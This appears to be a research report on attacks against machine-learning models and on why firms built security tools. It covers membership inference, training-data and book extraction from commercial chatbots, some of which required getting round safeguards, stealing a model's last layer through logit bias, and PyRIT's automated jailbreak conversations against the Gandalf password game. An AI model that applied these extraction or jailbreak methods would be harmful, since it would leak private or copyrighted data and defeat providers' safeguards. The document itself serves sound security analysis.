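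Results on medical text vary more. In *What Hard Tokens Reveal*, Jawad, Xiao and Wu (2026) ran a similar attack on models fine-tuned on two collections of clinical notes. At a 1% false-positive rate, the attack on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters identified 42.5% of the training notes from one collection but only 8.2% from the other, which consists of synthetic notes. Identifying even 8.2% would be serious if the notes came from a clinic for a single disease.

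Both attacks require the probability that the model assigns to each token in a text the attacker supplies. Anyone who can download the model can compute these probabilities, but users of a chatbot that returns only text can't see them. A hospital that publishes a fine-tuned model therefore takes a much larger risk than one that provides access only through such a chatbot.

### From typical faces to exact text

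Model inversion starts from a label and works back to an input. In 2015 Matt Fredrikson, Somesh Jha and Thomas Ristenpart used a person's name and a face-recognition model's confidence scores to produce a recognisable picture of that person's face. The search resembles an evasion attack that starts from a blank picture and changes the pixels until the model gives the name a high confidence score. It produces a picture typical of the label rather than a particular training photograph, so the attack does most harm when the label stands for one person. The label "fraud" in a bank's detector covers many people, so inverting it would at best reveal what a typical fraud looks like.

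Generative models can reproduce records from their training data. *Extracting training data from large language models* (Carlini and others, 2021) recovered hundreds of exact training passages by querying a model from outside. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that some of these passages were rare and sensitive, and cites later findings that larger models memorise more and that repeated text is easier to extract. In 2023, a team led by Milad Nasr extracted more than 10,000 exact passages from ChatGPT for about $200 in queries. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to behave as an assistant and not to continue arbitrary text, so the result showed that such training hides memorised text without removing it.

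Books are convenient for this kind of test because researchers can compare a model's output with the original. For *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to recover eleven books still in copyright, and some older ones, from four commercial models from August to September 2025. They counted only long passages that matched the original almost word for word. The table gives the largest share of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* they recovered in a single run.

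| Model | Share of the book recovered | Did the researchers have to get round safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 4.0% | Yes |

These are the study's most striking results. Most attempts recovered 10% of a book or less, and the settings differed between models, so the table does not rank the four companies. Famous novels are also easy to extract because copies and quotations of them appear all over the web. A customer's letter that appears once in the training data is much less likely to be recovered.

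Ahmed and colleagues reported the procedure to the four companies on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report. By late November, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chat application, though companies routinely retire old models. On 9 December the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

### How much of a text a model has memorised

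A model can produce a sentence from its training data without having memorised it, because a capable model can complete a predictable sentence it has never seen. One published test counts a quotation as memorised if a prompt shorter than the quotation can elicit it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) showed that this test also counts as memorised a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, years after the model was released.

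They propose repeating every test on comparable text that the model cannot have seen. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and 5,000 from entries dated after its training ended. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether it continued correctly. For 10-token continuations, it reproduced 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the unseen ones, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation was just good prediction. For 50-token continuations, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the single unseen passage it reproduced turned out to contain text from the training data.

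The same comparison can use probabilities in place of yes-or-no matches. A model's probability for a whole passage is the product of its probabilities for each token. To test one passage against *N* unseen ones, Cooper and colleagues compute

p-value = (1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high) / (*N* + 1)

and claim memorisation only if this is below a limit chosen in advance. With 5,000 unseen passages, the smallest false-positive rate the test can promise is 1 in 5,001, or 0.02%. The promise depends on the two sets of passages being alike in everything but membership, which in practice researchers can only approximate.

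For books, the researchers compared each title in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with a newer book by the same author. The highest probability that the model gave to any 50-token passage of the newer books' own prose was between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. The upper figure is equivalent to 38% per token. Passages that scored above the limit for their author covered more than two thirds of *The Da Vinci Code* (68.5%), just over half of *The Hunger Games* (53.3%) and a little under a third of *We Were Eight Years in Power* (31.3%). The model had memorised practically none of a fourth book, *Killer Instinct*.

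An attacker would never extract most of this memorised text. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ needs about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance of appearing, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts a second. In 100,000 attempts, an attacker could expect to recover 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* exactly, or 18.7% if small errors are allowed. These percentages are more relevant to what a model might reveal than the larger figures for total memorisation, which matter in disputes about what a model contains.

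Membership inference and extraction also succeed on different records. In one model trained by Hayes and colleagues, 713 of the 1,000 records that LiRA scored highest had been in the training data. Even the easiest of these to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. A firm therefore learns little about one kind of leak by testing its model for the other.

### Copying a model through its answers

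A simple model can give itself away completely. Suppose that a bank's fraud detector is a logistic regression with 20 features and that it returns an exact probability *p* for every input. The model computes

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*₂₀*x*₂₀

where the *x* values are the features. The unknowns are the 20 weights and the constant *b*, so 21 suitable queries are enough to solve for them. The simplest choice is one query with every feature at 0, which gives *b*, and then 20 queries that each set a single feature to 1. If the first query returns 0.12 and the next returns 0.18, the left-hand side is −1.99 and then −1.52, and the first weight is the difference, 0.48. Any other 21 queries also work if none of them repeats information contained in the rest.

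*Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) traces such equation-solving attacks to work by Florian Tramèr and others in 2016. Vassilev and colleagues report that an exact replica is generally out of reach, but this attack is an exception. It also depends heavily on what the model returns. If the bank rounds scores to two decimal places, the same two answers show only that the first weight is between 0.40 and 0.56, and the attacker needs more queries to narrow the range. A card thief sees no score and cannot set the features one by one, so this version of the attack threatens a scoring service open to programmers far more than a payment terminal.

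Large language models have billions of parameters and many non-linear steps, so nobody can solve for all the parameters this way. The last step, however, is linear. The model turns its input into a list of *h* internal numbers and multiplies them by a matrix **W** to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered this matrix from commercial models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024).

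The attack relies on the model's width, *h*, being much smaller than its vocabulary. If the width were 2 and the vocabulary had 3 tokens, each answer would be a point in three-dimensional space, but all the answers would lie on one plane. Somebody who collected a few answers would notice the plane and deduce that the width was 2. In the same way, Carlini and colleagues collected many full lists of scores from an open model and counted the independent directions among them. The count rose with each new list until it stopped at 2,048, the model's width. The directions also reveal **W**, up to an unknown mixing of its columns that leaves the outputs unchanged.

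No commercial service returned full lists of scores. But OpenAI and Google let programmers see the probabilities of the few most likely tokens and raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, a setting called logit bias. An attacker could combine these two features to reconstruct the full lists. With OpenAI's permission, the researchers tried the attack on its models.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole last layer |
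|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed the widths and asked the researchers not to publish those of the newer models. The stolen layer is a small part of a model and has no obvious use on its own. Carlini and colleagues know of no way to extend the method to a second layer, because the steps before the last one are not linear. But the attack did extract exact parameters from a commercial product, which many researchers, including some of the team, had considered impractical.

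### The providers' response

According to a companion web page, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the researchers built a working attack in November 2023 and notified the vulnerable services in December. After the usual 90 days, Google changed its interface to restrict queries that combine logit bias with token probabilities, and OpenAI did the same on 3 March 2024. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable.

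An outside developer reported in *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, that since 3 March the setting still influenced which tokens the model chose but no longer altered the probabilities it returned. Another developer described the same change in *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?* and added that OpenAI now returned up to 20 probabilities per token instead of 5. OpenAI had blocked the combined use of the two features while expanding one of them, which fits a targeted fix better than a general move toward secrecy.

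This is unusually direct evidence that an attack changed a product. The researchers described a specific weakness, and both firms altered the feature at fault within about three months. They did so in response to the research, according to the paper, whose authors include an OpenAI employee. However, the firms changed a setting in an interface, and this does not show that similar papers led them to build whole security tools.

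Later restrictions are harder to interpret. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum why recent Gemini models returned no token probabilities. The reply was that the 3.X models intentionally no longer return them, but it gave no reason. According to an OpenAI error message quoted in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, the company's reasoning models do not support token probabilities, yet developers in the same thread still got them from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. OpenAI also still documents logit bias for some models. Fear of copying may have contributed to these decisions, as may technical convenience.

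Models still leak small amounts of information wherever their output probabilities are available. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues needed only one query to identify a model's internal number format, a much less valuable secret than a layer of parameters. They found that GPT-4 used 32-bit numbers and GPT-4o a 16-bit format.

### What the practical defences achieve

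Removing duplicates from the training data is among the best-supported measures against extraction. Katherine Lee and others reported in 2021 that models trained on deduplicated text emitted memorised passages about ten times less often. Deduplication cannot catch every paraphrase and partial quotation of a famous book, and it does not prevent the repetition that comes from training on the same records several times. For fine-tuned models, the choice of fine-tuning method has a larger measured effect. At a 1% false-positive rate, Ilić and colleagues could identify 99.0% of the fine-tuning records in Llama-2 after full fine-tuning, but only 17.6% after LoRA. They tried only one LoRA configuration, and its protection weakened as models grew. Differentially private training, which Jawad and colleagues also tested, limits the influence of each record by design.

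Hiding scores works well against attacks that need them. It stops the published versions of the membership attacks on fine-tuned models, and Carlini and colleagues estimate that their attack costs ten times as much when the attacker cannot combine logit bias with probabilities. But an attacker who wants a model's abilities rather than its parameters can do without scores. Nie and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on school mathematics, which raised its accuracy from 4.0% to 44.6%, and then tried to transfer that gain to a copy of the original model. Training the copy on the fine-tuned model's top scores transferred 12% of the gain, training it on the complete scores transferred 56%, and training it on the written solutions, without any scores, transferred 96%. This setup favours the attacker, because the copy started from the same base model as its teacher. Even so, hiding the scores would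 leave the attacker with the most useful information, the written answers that customers pay for.

Query limits help most against attacks that need many queries. Finding the width of the smallest OpenAI model took up to 2 million queries, which a provider could notice or forbid. Extracting strongly memorised text takes far fewer, because a passage that the model produces half the time has a 97% chance of appearing within five attempts. Attackers can also spread their queries over many accounts. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) treats copying as something to detect by monitoring traffic in large batches, since a single query may look harmless even when it is part of an attack. Carlini and colleagues warn that attackers have often defeated earlier detectors of this kind.

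Output filters are the hardest measure to judge, because companies seldom publish tests with and without them. Ahmed and colleagues attacked complete products, with whatever filters and refusals the companies had installed. GPT-4.1 stopped after the first chapter of *Harry Potter*, so some safeguard probably worked, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 supplied most of the book on request. A filter that blocks only exact copies also misses near-copies. For *The Da Vinci Code*, an attacker who tolerates a few wrong words gets about 50% more text from the same number of attempts.

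## What large firms built and the reasons they gave

OpenAI and Google closed one gap that researchers had reported to them when they restricted access to token probabilities in 2024. A security tool is a larger commitment because a firm has to pay people to build and maintain it. Firms have explained their decisions to build these tools in release posts, technical papers and policy documents, which often cite the attacks the developers had in mind. Some also mention regulators, customers or funders.

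### Libraries of published attacks

Researchers at Google, Pennsylvania State University and other institutions began CleverHans, one of the first attack libraries, in September 2016. A user supplies a model and an input, and the software returns an adversarial example. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016), in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, gave a scientific reason for building it. A model that scores well under attack may be robust, or its creators may have programmed the attack badly. If everyone uses the same attack code, differences between models' scores can't come from differences in how the attack was programmed. When the developers fix a bug that affects benchmark results, they raise the library's major version number to show that old and new scores are not comparable.

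The report on the CleverHans library describes eleven attacks and credits each to the paper that introduced it. One is the gradient-sign method, whose main inventor, Ian Goodfellow, was also one of the library's lead developers, so attack research led directly to this tool. But CleverHans is weak evidence of why firms build security products, because it served researchers who wanted to compare results. Its authors came from 17 institutions, and the US Army Research Laboratory sponsored the research. A group at the University of Toronto has since taken over maintenance, according to CleverHans Lab. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the last code change to April 2024, so the library is effectively dormant.

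IBM released its Adversarial Robustness Toolbox on 17 April 2018 and announced it at RSA, a large security conference. The company's launch text, *The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* (2018), cites attacks shown by researchers as the reason, including glasses that defeat face recognition and patches that make a car misread a traffic sign. On the same day Muppidi (2018), chief technology officer of IBM Security, wrote that IBM built the toolbox because most earlier libraries contained only attacks, so developers who found a weakness had to look elsewhere for a defence. IBM wanted to collect every published method in one place. Muppidi conceded that criminals could not yet hack a parked car with adversarial examples. Neither text mentions an attack on an IBM customer, which suggests that IBM was responding to research and to attacks it expected.

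The clearest link between one paper and one feature is in IBM Research's *The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v0.3.0*, which announced a defence against backdoors in August 2018. It cited BadNets, a 2017 paper that had planted backdoors in image classifiers by poisoning the training data. In IBM's example, a network reads traffic signs correctly until someone attaches a yellow sticky note to a stop sign, which it mistakes for a speed limit sign. The defence compares the network's internal activity across training images that have the same label. Stop signs with sticky notes that are labelled "speed limit" produce different activity from real speed limit signs, so they tend to form a separate cluster, which a developer can inspect and remove.

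*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) traces evasion attacks to the 2013 work of Biggio and colleagues and describes 18 such attacks with their mathematics. In 2020, version 1.4 of the toolbox added model extraction and several attacks on the privacy of training data. IBM gave the project to the Linux Foundation in July 2020. The foundation counts 39 attack modules and 29 defence modules in the toolbox.

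The documentation of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox still includes four defences that Athalye and colleagues broke in 2018: PixelDefend, thermometer encoding, JPEG compression and Defense-GAN, although Defense-GAN kept part of its accuracy. Researchers need old defences for comparison, but a developer who picks one of these four for a product may get no protection.

IBM's toolbox was still in use in 2026, though its development had slowed. The latest version, 1.20.1, dates from July 2025, according to pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox*, which counted about 27,700 downloads in a 30-day period. That figure includes automated downloads by test systems, so the number of human users is lower. The software tracker OpenTrain recorded the last code change on 12 December 2025. Versions up to 1.20.1 have a vulnerability with a severity of 9.8 out of 10, according to releasealert.dev's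 *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox*. One component loads model files without a standard safety restriction, so a malicious file could run code on the tester's computer.

### Testing a classifier with IBM's toolbox

IBM also publishes HEART, an extension of the toolbox for people who test models for the US Department of Defense. A tutorial, HEART's *How to Create Defenses*, shows a complete test of an image classifier:

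1. Load the images. The tutorial uses 12 overhead photographs in six classes, such as fishing vessels and oil tankers, and resizes each to 224 by 224 pixels.
2. Load the model, here a network of 18 layers that has already learned these classes.
3. Put the model in a wrapper, a piece of code that records the input size, the number of classes, the range of pixel values and the loss function. The toolbox can then get predictions and gradients from any model in the same way.
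4. Choose an attack and its limit. The tutorial uses ten steps of projected gradient descent and lets each pixel change by at most 0.03 on a 0-to-1 scale, or just under 8 of the 256 brightness levels.
5. Run the attack and save the altered images.
6. Classify the original and the altered images and compare the answers with the correct labels.

The network classified 9 of the 12 original images correctly but only 4 of the altered ones. The tutorial then applies adversarial training and measures accuracy again.

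| Network and images | Original images correct | Altered images correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 9 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| After adversarial training, with the old altered images | 9 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| After adversarial training, with a new attack on the trained network | 9 of 12 | 4 of 12 |

The defence's whole gain disappears when the tutorial repeats the attack on the trained network. The second row shows three of the five lost images recovered, but those images were altered to attack the old network, so a tester who stopped there would overrate the defence. The training also used the same 12 images as the test, which should have made the defence look better than it was.

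The tutorial's detector has a similar weakness. It flagged all 12 altered images and none of the originals, but it had trained on those same images. It caught 3 of 12 images altered by a black-box attack that it had not trained on.

The sample is far too small to rate the model. With 9 correct answers out of 12, the true accuracy could plausibly be between about 47% and 91%. A real test would use hundreds or thousands of images and several attacks. The toolbox runs each attack correctly and quickly, but the tester still has to choose a relevant attack and run it against the defended model.

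### Microsoft's and NVIDIA's testing tools

Microsoft formed a red team for AI in 2018 and released Counterfit, a command-line program for attacking models, in May 2021. Counterfit mostly runs attacks from IBM's toolbox and from TextAttack, a similar library for text. Its commands resemble those security testers already use, and it logs each attack. According to Microsoft's post about the tool, Counterfit was "born out of our own need" to check the company's AI systems. Staff had been writing a separate attack script for each model, and then merged the scripts into a general tool. The post also cites a forecast by the consultancy Gartner and Microsoft's interviews with 28 organisations, most of which lacked suitable tools.

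Microsoft's claim that it built Counterfit for internal use is believable because it fits what the company did next. When Microsoft began to sell products based on language models, Counterfit lacked the attacks needed to test them. Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues (2024), in *PyRIT*, cite this shortcoming of the older tools and report that PyRIT, like Counterfit, began as a set of one-off scripts. Microsoft released PyRIT publicly in February 2024.

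PyRIT automates a conversation between an attacking language model and the system being tested. A tester sets a goal, such as getting the system to reveal a password. The attacking model writes a message, which optional converters can translate, rephrase or encode. PyRIT sends the message to the system, and a scorer, which can be a fixed rule or a third model, checks whether the reply meets the goal. If it doesn't, the attacking model uses the conversation so far to write another message. In one trial, PyRIT obtained the passwords for the first four of ten levels of Gandalf, a public game in which players try to get a chatbot to reveal a password.

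Lopez Munoz and colleagues list nine sources of attack techniques and benchmarks, nearly all of them recent papers on jailbreaks, and credit a partnership with Stanford University for adding two of the attacks. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) states the motive more explicitly, saying that there were too many possible attacks to test by hand and that this "motivated the development of PyRIT". Security was only part of the purpose. The red team also looks for hate speech, bias and bad responses to users in distress, all of which can occur without an attacker. Microsoft would probably have needed an automated tester for these even if nobody had published a jailbreak.

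The figures for PyRIT's use differ slightly. Lopez Munoz and colleagues report more than 100 operations with the tool by October 2024, while Microsoft's red team reports more than 80 operations covering more than 100 products by the same month. By either count, Microsoft used the tool extensively on its own products, which is better evidence of internal need than a press release statement.

NVIDIA's garak scans language models for known weaknesses, much as security scanners do for networks. Each of its probes sends many prompts of one type, and matching detectors check the replies for signs of failure. The tool then reports a failure rate for each probe. Lopez Munoz and colleagues describe garak as a structured way of probing language models, and PyRIT as more flexible because it also handles images, sound and long conversations. The computer scientist Leon Derczynski started garak in 2023,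 and NVIDIA later took over the project and funded it.

### Tools for private data

Google released TensorFlow Privacy for its TensorFlow machine-learning software in March 2019, and Facebook, now Meta, released Opacus for PyTorch, which it had developed, in August 2020. Both let developers train a neural network with differential privacy by changing a few lines of an ordinary training program. Google said it wanted models to learn general patterns rather than facts about particular people.

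In June 2020 Google added membership inference tests to TensorFlow Privacy, which let developers attack their own models before release without training shadow models. The tests were a direct response to attack research, but the main part of the library is based on differential privacy, which dates from 2006, when its inventors were worried about published statistics. The usual method of applying it to neural networks appeared in 2016, a year before the membership inference experiment by Shokri and colleagues. Google could have built the library for its theoretical appeal alone, although the attacks gave developers a reason to use it.

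Apple and Google have also built private cloud systems to address a different threat, that people with access to the servers could read users' data. Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. The phone encrypts each request so that only approved servers can read it. Apple says the servers keep no user data after they reply, and that even its own staff cannot see the data. Apple publishes the server software for outside researchers to inspect, and phones send data only to servers running that software. Google made similar promises about Private AI Compute, which it announced in November 2025 for its Gemini models.

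The private clouds are meant to protect users' requests from a dishonest employee, an intruder on the server or the company itself. Without that protection, any of them could read a request directly, with no need to attack the model. A user could still get a model running on a private cloud to repeat its training data. These clouds are among the most elaborate privacy systems that large firms have built for AI, but attacks on machine learning explain little about why firms built them. A firm that wants people to send it personal messages and photographs has an obvious commercial reason to promise that nobody will look at them.

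### Shared lists of attacks

Firms have also published frameworks, which give security staff common names for attacks and a list of things to check, but contain no defences. Microsoft and MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix in October 2020 with IBM, NVIDIA and other partners. They modelled it on ATT&CK, MITRE's widely used catalogue of how intruders behave in computer networks. Each column of the matrix covers a tactic, such as gaining access or stealing data, and lists techniques for achieving it. In 2021 the matrix became MITRE ATLAS.

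MITRE (2023) says ATLAS draws on real-world observations, red-team demonstrations and "the state of the possible from academic research". An entry in ATLAS doesn't prove that criminals use the technique, so the case studies attached to it are worth checking. In March 2023 Microsoft and MITRE also released Arsenal, which combines ATLAS with Counterfit and a MITRE program that imitates intruders. A security team can use it to rehearse an attack on a model as one step in a larger break-in. At release it had only a few attacker profiles.

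Google published its Secure AI Framework in June 2023. It lists four risks specific to AI: theft of a model, poisoning of its training data, prompt injection and extraction of confidential training data. Researchers had published papers on three of these for years, but prompt injection had become widely known only in September 2022. The framework's six recommendations are general, and a firm could follow them all without measuring its models' accuracy under attack. They include extending existing security controls to AI systems, monitoring inputs and outputs, and considering each model's risks within the business process that uses it.

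OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, has published a list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models since 2023. Volunteers from many companies write it. The 2025 edition ranks prompt injection first, disclosure of sensitive information second, and data and model poisoning fourth. Model theft had its own entry in 2023, but the 2025 edition covers it under "unbounded consumption", along with attacks that run up a customer's computing bill. Several other entries concern familiar software problems, such as untrustworthy suppliers and programs that act on a model's output without checking it. In December 2025 OWASP added a separate list for AI agents, dated 2026, which begins with attacks that hijack an agent's goal.

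### Guardrails from the cloud providers

The large cloud firms sell guardrails as services that a customer can place around almost any language model. Microsoft's Prompt Shields checks user prompts for jailbreaks and documents for hidden instructions. Google Cloud's Model Armor screens prompts and replies, and also looks for leaked personal data and malicious links. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails blocks topics the customer has ruled out, masks personal details, and can compare an answer with a source document to catch invented facts. Meta and NVIDIA give away comparable software. Meta's Llama Guard is a language model that labels text as safe or unsafe, and NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails lets developers write rules for what a chatbot may discuss and do.

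Only some of these functions deal with attackers. A bank that uses Bedrock Guardrails to stop its chatbot from giving investment advice is worried about ordinary customers and its regulator. The existence of guardrail products is therefore poor evidence that attacks drove demand. But some features, such as scanning documents for hidden instructions, serve only to counter attacks.

### How quickly tools followed attacks

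An attack always comes before the matching feature, because a tool cannot include an attack that nobody has invented. The length of the delay is therefore better evidence of firms' motives than the order, since firms reacting mainly to attack papers should have reacted fairly quickly.

| Attack | Published | Matching feature | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-sign attack | 2014 | Attack code in CleverHans | 2016 |
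| Projected gradient descent | 2017 | Attack code in IBM's toolbox | 2018 |
| Backdoors (BadNets) | 2017 | Backdoor detection in IBM's toolbox | 2018 |
| Membership inference | 2017 | Tests in TensorFlow Privacy and IBM's toolbox | 2020 |
| Model extraction by solving equations | 2016 | Attack code in IBM's toolbox | 2020 |

IBM took about a year to respond to new work on backdoors, but about three years to add membership inference and four to add model extraction. One possible explanation is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018 and made leaks of personal data more expensive. IBM Research's post on version 1.4 of the *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* supports this explanation, attributing the strong interest in privacy attacks among business users and researchers to "stringent regulations for data and privacy protection".

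The law cannot fully explain the pattern, though. IBM added model extraction in the same release, and the GDPR does not protect a company's model from copying. The toolbox had also started with image classifiers, and extending it to other models and types of data took time. The delays are consistent with IBM taking its list of attacks from research, and with customers and regulators influencing which ones it worked on first.

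### Legal duties

The EU's AI Act now names several of these attacks. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, to withstand attempts by outsiders to change their behaviour or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The article sets no minimum accuracy under attack, and the words "where appropriate" leave developers considerable discretion.

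Under the original Act, these duties would apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, and until August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The bank's fraud detector would not fall under the credit-scoring category, because the Act exempts systems that detect financial fraud from it. Separate duties, including adversarial testing, have applied to the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025.

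IBM started its toolbox in 2018, three years before the Commission proposed the EU AI Act, so Article 15 cannot have been the cause. The Act's influence on Microsoft's Counterfit is less clear. Microsoft released the tool less than two weeks after the proposal, which already mentioned data poisoning and adversarial examples. Microsoft must have built it before then, but large firms usually know what regulators are planning, so the coming law may still have played a part. The release post mentions the company's own principles for responsible AI but no law.

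Legislators could write "adversarial examples" into Article 15 of the EU AI Act only because researchers had discovered and named them. If a firm now buys a testing tool to comply with that article, attack research is still part of the cause.

In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, issued Opinion 28/2024 on AI models. Whether a model is anonymous matters commercially because the GDPR does not apply to anonymous information. Many developers had argued that models are anonymous because they contain only numbers. The Board rejected this as a general rule and asked regulators to decide case by case. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting any person's data directly from the model is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of obtaining it through queries, whether on purpose or by accident.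 Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

As evidence, the Board suggests tests against membership inference, model inversion, reconstruction and the repetition of training data, among other attacks. This gives a firm a legal reason to run the tests in IBM's toolbox or TensorFlow Privacy. Because the standard protects each person, a developer cannot meet it just by showing that attacks have low overall accuracy. Google and IBM released their tests more than four years before the opinion, so it did not prompt them to build the tools, though it may keep such tools in use.

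### Funding, customers and reputation

Government money helped sustain IBM's toolbox. DARPA, the US military's research agency, brought together IBM, MITRE, Google Research and others in its *GARD* programme to find defences that work against broad classes of attack. DARPA lists the toolbox among the programme's results, and the toolbox's PyPI page, *adversarial-robustness-toolbox*, acknowledges a DARPA contract. The toolbox already existed when GARD began. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA’s New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*, the programme's manager says GARD built on IBM's earlier work and "made it better". The funding therefore helps explain why the toolbox grew after 2020, but not why IBM began it.

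IBM's *Hardened Extension of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (HEART)* is a clearer case of customer demand. IBM lists support for Department of Defense uses first among its benefits, followed by compatibility with a set of testing standards. HEART contains only an essential subset of the attacks in the full toolbox. IBM would more likely have added attacks than removed them if the latest research had been its main motive.

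The evidence for a sales motive is mostly circumstantial. IBM gives the toolbox away and lets anyone use it in commercial products. But two technology chiefs from its security business announced it at a trade conference, and in 2020 the company added it to Cloud Pak for Data, a platform it sells. Free software can attract buyers to paid products, so IBM may have taken these steps to increase sales, but it may also have simply wanted people to use the software. The link to sales is more direct for guardrails, since cloud customers pay for them by the amount of text checked.

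Reputation is a harder motive to test, because almost any security tool makes its owner look responsible. IBM's launch post refers to the company's principles for trustworthy technology, and Microsoft's post on Counterfit quotes an Airbus researcher who calls the release a sign that industry takes the problem seriously. A tool built only for publicity would probably get little use inside the firm and few updates after launch. Microsoft's red team has used Counterfit and PyRIT, if the company's account is accurate, and IBM was still updating its toolbox seven years after launch.

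### How far to trust a stated reason

A release note that cites a paper on an attack shows that the developers knew of the attack, and a feature built around that attack is strong evidence that the paper influenced the design. Developers would have little reason to write code that finds clusters of poisoned training images if they had never heard of backdoors. For individual features, the documents from IBM and Microsoft support a causal link between research and product about as well as public documents can.

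The reasons given in release posts are weaker evidence about the decision to fund a whole tool, because the writers choose reasons that will appeal to readers. A danger shown by researchers sounds better than a request from the sales team. Statements that work against the writer's interest deserve more trust. Muppidi had reason to exaggerate the threat when promoting a security product, yet admitted that criminals were not using adversarial examples against cars. IBM's remark about privacy regulations is also fairly credible, because the post would have read just as well without it.

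The documents also cover only tools that firms built and published. Many companies could read the same attack papers after 2013 and released nothing. Perhaps they faced less risk, had smaller budgets or tested their models in private. Without knowing their reasons, nobody can tell from release posts how often an attack paper leads to a tool, or whether IBM would have built its toolbox a few years later anyway. Internal budget requests and minutes would be better evidence, but firms rarely publish them.

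## What surveys, interviews and product counts show

Release posts come from the few companies that built and published security tools. Surveys and interviews also cover companies that might use such tools, including those that have done nothing about attacks. If attacks drive demand for defences, people at these companies should know about the attacks, worry about them and spend money on protection.

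### Interviews at 28 organisations

For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), all at Microsoft, interviewed 28 organisations. At each one they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, sometimes the same person. Eighteen had more than 1,000 employees, and ten worked in cybersecurity.

All 28 organisations said the security of their AI systems mattered to their business, but only three said they were securing their models. Twenty-two said they were not, and three government bodies gave no satisfactory answer. Only five organisations had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and six were ready to assign staff to it. One security analyst, whose main worries were targeted phishing emails and malware, said attacks on models looked "futuristic".

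Many analysts assumed that popular machine-learning software already resisted attacks, perhaps because large companies such as Google and Facebook had released it. One organisation that rented its models from a cloud provider expected the provider to make them robust. Such expectations give cloud companies a commercial reason to build defences, even when their customers know little about the attacks.

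The interviewers asked each organisation which single attack would harm it most. Ten chose poisoning, six chose model extraction, and only two chose adversarial examples, the main focus of CleverHans and the first version of IBM's toolbox. This supports the view that the developers of those libraries took their priorities from research papers rather than from potential users' worries, though IBM's own customers might have answered differently.

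Kumar and colleagues suggest that poisoning ranked first because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users had taught to post abuse. A financial technology firm mentioned Tay when explaining its fear of bad recommendations. This one well-publicised incident may therefore have influenced these organisations more than years of experiments on photographs.

The paper's figures do not fully agree. In the introduction, 25 of 28 organisations lacked the right tools, but in the findings it was 22 of 25. The larger figure probably includes the three government bodies that gave no clear answer. The choices of most harmful attack add up to 29, although each of the 28 organisations could choose only one. The counts of organisations by type also add up to 29, so the researchers may have counted one organisation twice. A later version from March 2021 has the same mismatches. They hardly affect the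 main result, since even 22 of 28 would mean that almost four in five organisations lacked the right tools.

The sample included no start-ups and many security firms, which should know more about attacks than most companies do, so awareness at other companies was probably even lower. Microsoft sells security products and so had some interest in finding a gap in the market. The team asked for a shared catalogue of attacks modelled on MITRE's, and Microsoft and MITRE released their threat matrix later that year.

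### Attacks and defences reported by 139 practitioners

Grosse and colleagues used an anonymous questionnaire to ask whether anybody had circumvented the participants' AI systems. Of the 139 participants, 24 (17%) said yes, and eight of them had seen it happen more than four times. Asked to describe the worst case, only five people described something that counted as an attack on machine learning. Six described data breaches, four described ordinary security incidents such as the theft of computing power to mine cryptocurrency, and nine gave too little detail to classify.

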